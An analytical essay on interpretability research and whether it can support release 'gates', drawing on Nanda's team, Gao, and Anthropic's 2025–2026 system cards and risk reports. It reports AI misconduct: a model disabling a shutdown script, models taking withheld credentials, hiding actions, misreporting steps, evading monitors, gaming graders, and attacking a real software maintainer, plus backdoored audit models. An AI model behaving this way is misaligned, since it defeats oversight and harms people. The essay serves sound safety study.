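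Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening" but said these alone did not justify changing direction. They did so because autoencoders had also given disappointing results in steering models and removing knowledge from them, and most of the clear successes came from rather contrived tasks. They gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it, though they still thought autoencoders useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

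The experiment doesn't settle how good autoencoders are. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe, because "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many ideas that a few features can't capture. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection. He added that a linear probe hardly counts as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine what it has learned.

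Marks's point matters for a gate because the winning method detected harmful intent without explaining anything. It also needed thousands of labelled examples. Researchers can easily collect harmful prompts, but they have no comparable collection of leading models that secretly plot against their developers.

### Why Nanda stopped expecting reliable detection

In May 2025, Nanda replied in a personal capacity to Dario Amodei's recent essay on the urgency of interpretability. He argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent AI was safe. He roughly defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

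Nanda had once believed the opposite. The argument that had persuaded him starts from the fact that a deceptive AI can tell its developers whatever they want to hear. Faking its internal computations seems much harder, so developers should look there for the truth. He now thought that this argument demanded a rigour from behavioural tests that interpretability could not provide either. (He had first aimed the post at the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, then corrected it because Amodei had not explicitly gone that far.)

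Nanda gave several reasons for his pessimism. Current tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others, and researchers can't tell how much the tools have missed because they have no correct answers to check against. Models seem to combine some tidy structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. He guessed that deception would be in the tidy part, but he couldn't be sure. Most of the best results came from small or outdated models. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

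The greatest difficulty for a gate is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding the mechanism behind a deception is good evidence that a model is deceptive, but researchers who find nothing may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. Nanda was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to expose a bad model than to clear a good one, which a gate would require.

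He was not very confident in this forecast. A new way of building models could change the outcome, and he didn't feel able to predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems might discover if they worked on the problem.

Nanda still wanted companies to invest in interpretability, as one layer of protection among several. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more resource-intensive check. Researchers could also change a model's internal activity to make it less likely to detect that it was being tested, or use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour and then check them by other means. A layer like this can be useful without being more accurate than the others if it fails in different cases.

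Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the two methods together miss only 8%. But if the probe catches only models that the behavioural tests already catch, together they still miss 20%. A judge would need to know how often both methods miss the same models, which cannot be calculated from each method's accuracy alone.

In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested in his introduction that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should, in combination with other techniques, help people muddle through. Detection at that rate would still miss about a fifth of the concepts the model used, which might be acceptable for everyday monitoring but not as proof that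 the model has no hidden plan.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

The team announced its new approach on 1 December 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models, including the team's own attempts, had made disappointing progress. They would now start from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a "North Star", and find a "proxy task" to test progress towards it on current models.

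For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task can be an auditing game like those Hubinger considered, using a model trained to have a secret aim. Researchers should begin with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and invent new methods only when those fail. They may still follow their curiosity, but should stop after about two weeks to look for an objective test of their findings.

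The team drew this lesson from its work on autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that week, Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve reconstruction scores without knowing what a better score was good for, and had learned more from trying autoencoders on real tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, as when Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

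A study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this approach. Researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model could edit the shutdown script, and it sometimes disabled the script even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This behaviour looked like self-preservation.

The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. They then made it clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They had found a convincing explanation without examining the model's internals at all. (Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for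 every model.)

An explanation like this would presumably pass Hubinger's test of understanding, since he wanted to leave the choice of method open. A gate that required evidence from a model's internals would make the developer do more work to reach the same answer.

Nanda and colleagues warned that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also pointed out that in a well-known experiment on uncovering a model's hidden aims, the investigators had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

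The team answered "Maybe?" when asked whether they were just giving up, because they had abandoned complete reverse-engineering but still aimed to make advanced AI safe. They denied that they were trying to prove their usefulness to Google and said they had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. Outsiders can't check this, but Stephen Casper, who has no obvious reason to please Google, had made similar arguments.

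### The case for seeking full understanding

Leo Gao replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), comparing much current work to fixing a program by changing settings until it runs. Such a fix may stop working at any time because nobody knows why it worked. A developer that understands why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail, especially in future systems that differ greatly from today's.

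Gao also thought the ambitious approach was making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. With 64 channels per head, the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check that nothing else was essential, they replaced the activity in the rest of the model with average values.

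They achieved this by training new models designed to be easy to understand, rather than by explaining a model that people already use. Gao hoped the approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He conceded that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but thought the potential reward made it worth trying.

One reader replied that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in it could change the answer. Another defended Gao, arguing that the pragmatic approach is limited because the more developers rely on a signal from inside a model, the more they encourage models that hide it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that each of the two camps had understood something important and missed something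 else.

The two sides disagree less about the current state of the science than about where to invest. Gao wrote that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures of understanding researchers could devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and they have little incentive to adopt stricter ones, because a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than the last. Gao wanted the field to reward rigour more. A company that needed to pass a gate would have even more reason to prefer weaker measures.

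### Results from 2026

New evidence has strengthened the case against relying on autoencoders' reconstruction scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can score fairly well on reconstruction while missing almost all of the true features.

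Interpretability researchers have also found a promising alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Better descriptions allow more accurate reconstructions. Kantamneni had earlier led the study that found little advantage in sparse autoencoders.

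On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed those using other methods. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which addresses the weakness Nanda's team had noticed in the earlier hidden-aim experiment. But the tool's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

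*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises the whole approach, using this tool as an example. It objects that readers cannot trace a description back to the part of the model's activity that produced it, and that the description may include reasoning that never occurred in the original model. It also argues more generally that researchers who must beat behavioural methods on a metric will keep whatever improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. This is a fair warning, but a useful tool with known errors is still worth having as long as nobody treats its output as an exact record of the model's reasoning.

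Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but it may reveal less about the newer models that Lindsey describes. This makes examining models' internals more urgent without making the methods for doing so more reliable.

### When a strict gate becomes a ban

If Nanda is right, a gate that demanded high reliability would stop the most advanced models indefinitely, not just delay them. Even testing for 99.9% reliability would be a huge task. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 99.9% of deceptive models, a judge would have to see it catch about 3,000 in a row, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. Researchers would first have to build 3,000 suitably varied deceptive models, and these might not resemble one that became deceptive on its own.

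Some people would welcome a ban. Nanda listed not building superintelligence among the options, along with getting earlier AI systems to find better methods and going ahead without reliable safeguards. But a ban wouldn't create the incentive Hubinger described, which depends on companies expecting the research to succeed. Supporters of a gate who expect it to act as a ban should argue openly for a ban instead of promising a boom in interpretability research.

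Lowering the standard creates the opposite problem. Suppose the rule only required a developer to examine its model with the best available tools and report any sign of deception. Today's tools could miss a great deal, so a developer could follow the rule honestly, find nothing and still know very little about whether the model was safe. Presenting that result as proof of safety to justify a release would be safety-washing.

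A gate between these extremes could require a developer to explain every serious incident it has observed, as Nanda's team did with the shutdown problem, and to show that its interpretability methods find planted faults that behavioural tests miss. The research needed to pass such a gate seems achievable. But passing it would give the public much less assurance than supporters of a strict gate want, and the rule would have to make that clear.

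### How a gate could fund the wrong method

If a government had written a gate in mid-2024, soon after Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, it might reasonably have required every developer to train one on each new model and explain a certain share of the model's activity. Companies would have hired researchers and bought computing power, and the reconstruction scores would probably have improved. The gate would have been a success by the usual measures of investment.

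Nanda's team reached its negative conclusion the following March and could change direction immediately. Under the imagined gate, it would have had to keep producing autoencoders until the government rewrote the rule, and companies that had built expensive systems to comply might have opposed rewriting it. The money would have funded real research, but much of that research would have served only to pass the test.

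The work would not all have been wasted, because autoencoders remain useful for exploration. Google DeepMind itself released a large new set of them for outside researchers in December 2025. But a company should be free to decide how much that use is worth.

A gate can avoid naming a method, as the car emission rules did, but this helps only if the test measures the right result. A limit on reconstruction error would favour autoencoders even without mentioning them, but any method could compete on a test with planted faults.

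### Would the candour survive a gate?

Google DeepMind's researchers published unwelcome results about autoencoders, a method they had spent a year on, admitted "significant tactical errors" and told others not to expect too much. This is good evidence that people inside a large AI company can be frank about interpretability. But their frankness did the company little harm, because Google did not need autoencoders to work to release a Gemini model, and Anthropic had promoted them at least as prominently.

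The company's publicity was also more enthusiastic than its researchers were. In the month that Nanda's team explained its disappointment, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a new set of autoencoders and related tools, and compared it to a microscope that lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". This was ordinary marketing for a free research tool, and no release depended on it. It was therefore not safety-washing, though it shows how easily a company can describe a method more generously than the people who know it best.

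If the release of a Gemini model had depended on the March 2025 study, managers could have presented the same numbers very differently, announcing that Google's probes detected harmful intent with a score of 0.999, even on jailbreaks absent from their training data. This would have been true, but the probes detected harmful intent in users, not in the model, and did not show how the model worked. A judge who read only the announcement might have mistaken it for evidence that Google understood the model.

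Researchers would still have reasons to be honest, including their reputations and their fear of dangerous AI. But they would be asking their employer to publish findings that could delay a product worth billions, and the employer could keep those findings private without lying. The judge at a gate would therefore need the power to demand every relevant test, including the failures, much as the EPA did with carmakers. Researchers would also need to be free to report results directly.

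## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's release decisions, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's system cards include interpretability findings about its new models, even unflattering ones, so they show what a company does with such evidence around the time of a release. The findings have sometimes led Anthropic to fix its training, but none of its stated reasons for restricting a model in April or June 2026 came from interpretability. It raised its estimate of alignment risk in August 2026 because of incidents on real computer systems.

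### Models that recognise a test

Much of the evidence about a model's safety comes from staged tests. A researcher, or another AI model playing a user, gives the model a chance to lie, cheat or help a criminal, and records what it does. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results don't predict how it will behave in real use.

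Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Mythos 5 came across a prescription for a blood thinner at ten times the normal dose. A machine was about to dispense it with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and tried to work out the "correct" behaviour. It decided to raise the alarm without changing the prescription itself. That may well have been the right choice, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real pharmacy.

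Reading a model's text reveals awareness of being tested only when the model puts it into words. Interpretability researchers can also look for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity and try to suppress it. They subtract the pattern associated with being tested, run the test again and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, and has continued to use the technique. It describes the usual result as "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, but has not stated how large an increase would stop a release.

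### A day's wait for Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger advance than most of Anthropic's models. According to its *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried Anthropic enough to add a new step. For 24 hours, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the first usable version and kept it out of the internal tools in which a model writes and runs code on company systems. It did this to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would damage Anthropic from the inside.

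Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They tested the model's behaviour with and without its evaluation awareness suppressed, replayed a week of real coding requests, and tried to persuade it to steal its own parameters. They combined the findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

This was a gate in outline, and interpretability supplied part of the evidence. It had a trigger, a judge and a consequence, though the judge worked for Anthropic and the consequence was a delay to internal use. It had no published standard. Anthropic calls it a "coarse go/no-go check" but does not explain which result would have meant "no go".

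The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning a consistent hidden agenda, and recommended going ahead. But it noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor flagging them. The model also sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by reporting steps it had not carried out. Anthropic released the model to its staff on 24 February.

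The check missed the most worrying behaviour. During later testing and internal use, early versions of the model got around restrictions, obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It acknowledges that it did not know the risk was this high when it first gave its staff the model.

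Anthropic offers several explanations. Its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, the small group of testers could not try as many situations as the whole company later did, and the time limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a day. Later monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, a check of 100,000 transcripts would have about a 10% chance of including even one case.

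Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, with practice runs beforehand. The check set a useful precedent because the company held back a model from its own staff until a safety review was complete. But it also shows that a developer may learn little from a gate it expects to pass within a day.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, to help them defend that software. The main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic says its scaling policy did not require this decision. The company's clearest case of holding back a model in this period was therefore a response to abilities that ordinary capability tests had shown.

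### What researchers saw inside the model

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. They also used an "activation verbalizer", the part of a natural language autoencoder that describes internal activity in words. They chose features for concepts such as deception and flagged training transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. This threshold would flag about 1% of transcripts for each feature even if they resembled the comparison set, so Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and people read the most concerning ones.

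When early versions of the model broke rules, features related to rule violations, concealment and security risks were often active, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign that it recognised a problem. In one case, the model had been told not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that the breach was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating became active. The model then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

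Here interpretability helped distinguish an accident from the cover-up that followed. But a careful reader could have caught the cover-up from the text alone, because the model had written that its range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence was most useful for judging what the text left unclear.

Steering experiments showed that these features are hard to use as warnings of misbehaviour. In one case, the model was searching for credentials it should not have had, and researchers changed the strength of a feature for unsafe code. When they weakened the feature, the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the misbehaviour, because the model more often stopped and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more likely and a larger one made it less likely.

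The researchers think such features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. If so, a judge who saw one become active could not tell whether the model was about to break a rule or hold back. Strengthening patterns associated with peace or relaxation unexpectedly made destructive actions more common, while strengthening those associated with frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model reasoned before acting.

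Hubinger wanted developers to know why training had produced a particular model, but interpretability helped less with this question. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased during the later stages of training, and the researchers struggled to attribute these changes to particular internal patterns. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which requires no access to the model's internals.

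The evidence on evaluation awareness was clearer. The table gives Anthropic's results, mostly from the verbalizer, and excludes tests that explicitly mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

| Where researchers looked | Share showing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Model's turns in staged tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Whole conversations in staged tests | About 29%, counting only unstated awareness |
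| Model's turns in real coding sessions | About 0.3% |

The figure for conversations is higher because one conversation contains many turns. Awareness was about 25 times as common in test turns as in real ones, so the model could evidently distinguish many tests from ordinary work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tests involved higher stakes than most coding sessions, and a real emergency might also make the model suspect a test.

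When the researchers suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version of the model, it became more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Even with this suppression, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without it. Anthropic concluded that it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Anthropic also warned that the verbalizer can invent details, and that a simpler probe for the same awareness was noisy and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

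Anthropic then changed the training, mainly in response to the model's behaviour. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that incidents during early internal use led the company to add training exercises that penalised this kind of recklessness. Monitoring the model's internals also revealed some faulty training tasks, which Anthropic sometimes fixed. The company did not directly reward or punish the model for its internal activity, in keeping with Amodei's advice to treat interpretability like a hidden exam.

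### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, as it had with Mythos Preview, because of the model's dangerous abilities.

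Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5 much more thoroughly than those of Mythos Preview. It had checked samples of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, but for most of the later training of Mythos 5 it ran probes on every transcript. An AI investigator then used interpretability tools to study the worrying cases, looking for places where the model's internal activity did not match its stated reasoning. No law or company rule required monitoring on this scale, so it counts as real investment.

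The investigator found, for example, that Mythos 5 had described an image in detail when it had received none. The verbalizer repeatedly labelled the description as made up, although nothing in the model's answer suggested doubt. In another case, the model abandoned a thorough search after one step. Its internal activity suggested that it associated the task with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. Anthropic cautions that such output shows only that the model associates a situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about the idea or acting on it.

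The researchers also studied "grader awareness", a model's recognition that its work will be scored during training. They found it was common in some coding exercises and grew as training went on. The model usually seemed only to expect a grade, but sometimes it seemed to shape its work to please the grader. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the verbalizer did, and the researchers could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders at all.

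The researchers suppressed grader awareness to see whether it mattered. The model then made fewer showy remarks about how carefully it was following instructions, and its scores fell, but its solutions to the coding problems changed little. Grader awareness was also low in real use. Anthropic did not think the results were cause for concern about the model's alignment and made no changes to training in direct response.

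This decision was defensible, but it left open the important question of whether training a model to please graders might make it more willing to exploit rules elsewhere. The researchers described a direct test, which was to strengthen grader awareness and look for more cheating, but they did not report running it. They argued that such a tendency should have shown up in their other tests, but acknowledged that evaluation awareness might have compromised those tests. A gate with a written standard could have required the experiment before release.

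Measuring evaluation awareness had also become harder. Anthropic compared three methods, which were a set of probes, the verbalizer, and asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three found high rates of awareness in staged tests and the lowest rates in tests built from real coding sessions, but they agreed only weakly about which tests the model had recognised. The probes indicated that the tests built from real sessions were about as convincing as real work, while the other two methods found much more awareness in those tests. A developer that had to pass a gate could choose the method that gave the most favourable result, but Anthropic published the results of all three and acknowledged that some or all of the methods might be flawed.

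The suppression experiment was less conclusive than the one in April. The researchers suppressed three patterns, but only one both clearly reduced the model's stated awareness and increased its misbehaviour. As a control, they steered with irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed the amount of misbehaviour about as much as the suppressed patterns did, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

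Anthropic remained "fairly confident" that it could test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, partly because its earlier models had behaved in real use much as the tests had predicted.

### How little of "very low" rests on interpretability

Anthropic's risk reports combine evidence of this kind into a single judgement of the danger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for these reports, assessed the models the company had released by the summer of 2025. The labels the reports use for the level of risk have changed little since then.

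| Date | Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | "Very low" in the detailed assessment, "low" in the summary |
| August 2026 | Low |

The two labels in June appeared in the same system card. The inconsistency may just be loose wording, but two months later Anthropic treated a move from one label to the other as important. In April, Anthropic did not define "very low" as a probability, so the label is hard for outsiders to check.

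In its April update, Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt serious harm and that the company would probably catch it if it did. The first claim rests mainly on experience with earlier models, checks on the training data, behavioural tests and observation of the model at work inside the company. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also began with prior expectations and an alignment assessment. In the April update, Anthropic adds only that it is "further reassured" by the limited interpretability work it had done on recent models.

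Anthropic relies more on interpretability to answer the objection that the model might have recognised the tests. Its main answer, though, is that it watched the model doing real work, which evaluation awareness cannot distort in the same way. It treats steering as "some evidence" about more extreme situations, where real use provides little data. It admits that it had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It also had not used steering in its most realistic tests.

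Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion without the interpretability findings. Giving them little weight is appropriate for methods this uncertain, and it makes the charge of safety-washing harder to sustain, because the company did not claim that examining the model's internals had shown it to be safe.

The April update contains other reasons for caution. It considers six ways a misaligned model could do serious damage, such as by undermining safety research, and rates every safeguard against them as weak or moderate. Anthropic also disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes, which may have taught the model to keep some thoughts out of its reasoning.

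The most important disclosure concerned a test of the auditing process. Anthropic had trained four models to misbehave, one at a time, and checked whether its auditors could tell. The latest model introduced flaws into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit did not detect this. Anthropic replied that the model would have done no harm because nothing its staff currently did with AI would have triggered the behaviour. That could change as soon as they adopted a new tool.

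Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that one test of its training monitor had covered a key component rather than the whole system. The correction made the evidence look slightly weaker, and few outsiders would have noticed if the company had not made it.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident during a July test of Mythos 5. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards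 but had intentionally given the model internet access.

In the British test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In October Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test is a useful check on the June assessment, which had rated the risk very low. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5 in internal use had found no overtly malicious actions. However, the June system card reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal and internally represented them as forbidden. Before release, the institute had also found that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotaging research when testers had written the first steps. Anthropic did not consider this result actively dangerous, because those steps were artificial.

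The June assessment had therefore identified the general problem but not predicted how serious it could become. The British test also differed from normal use, since ordinary customers cannot switch off the safeguards. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was likely to attack anyone, but it weakens Anthropic's argument that its models behave in the real world much as the company expects from its tests.

Evaluation awareness makes the incident harder to interpret. A model that treats a hacking exercise as simulated may be less restrained, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The institute examined this possibility by replaying the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, although it often classified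 such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

This is evidence against the excuse that Mythos 5 thought it was playing a game, unless it disbelieved what the testers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests better, and finding out how much would require more reliable internal measurements than Anthropic had in June.

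The risk report that followed in August raised the alignment risk estimate from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its case probably still justified "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

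Anthropic made that cautious decision without waiting for a full explanation, and on 31 August it was still analysing the incidents. The interpretability evidence did not prompt the change. Researchers had known since April that the models internally represented some of their own actions as forbidden, but Anthropic raised the rating only after models had acted against real targets.

The higher rating also did not lead Anthropic to slow its overall AI development. As Axios noted, the company wrote in the August report that it did not plan to release a stronger internal model, which it calls Model 2, but it was not slowing its other work.

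### Who checked the evidence

Anthropic's first search for incidents was incomplete. The company later explained that the AI agents it relied on to search its records had missed a set of transcripts from models with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. They found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

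That incident happened in January, but Anthropic still didn't know about it in April and June, when it cited its good experience with earlier models. One incident doesn't prove that the models had hidden goals, but it shows that warning signs can be absent because nobody has looked in the right place. Preparing evidence for an outsider helped the company find its mistake before the outsider had reached any conclusion.

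Outside reviewers have had a limited role in most of these decisions. METR reviewed the practice report in 2025, and Anthropic published the review alongside it. Before the June release, METR assessed whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it thought the model probably could not do so fully and reliably on projects lasting several weeks, but it said a more confident judgement would require more time, more tests and more information from the company. This assessment did not examine whether Anthropic had drawn the right conclusions from its interpretability findings.

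In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of the risk reports but had changed his mind. He credited Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, such as that Mythos Preview had run for about two weeks without its biological safeguards through an access route that Anthropic later closed. He gave this credit on the condition that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which matters because readers can judge only what the company chooses to publish.

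### Would any result have stopped a release?

The favourable reading of this record is that interpretability is becoming a normal part of safety testing even though no gate requires it. Anthropic paid for extensive monitoring, tested its methods against one another and published results that embarrassed it.

The less favourable reading is that Anthropic has lost little by being candid. It chooses the tests, decides what the results mean and has not named an interpretability result that would block a release. If researchers find that a model represents its own actions as breaking rules, the company can describe this as a reason for further work, and if they find little change after suppressing evaluation awareness, it can cite the result as reassurance. Both responses may be reasonable, but if every result is compatible with going ahead, the evidence isn't a condition of release.

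Neither reading shows safety-washing in Anthropic's use of interpretability. The company made modest claims about its methods and published the methods' main weaknesses alongside those claims. Its "very low" rating for Mythos 5 looks too confident in hindsight, but Anthropic explained the rating and revised it within about two months.

Suppose Anthropic had adopted a stricter rule and promised to release a model only if its auditors could detect every deliberately misaligned model in a set of exercises. On the April evidence, which included the failed audit, it would have had to delay even the limited release of Mythos Preview. Such a rule might be too strict, because the company had chosen a behaviour that was hard to detect, and no audit will catch everything.
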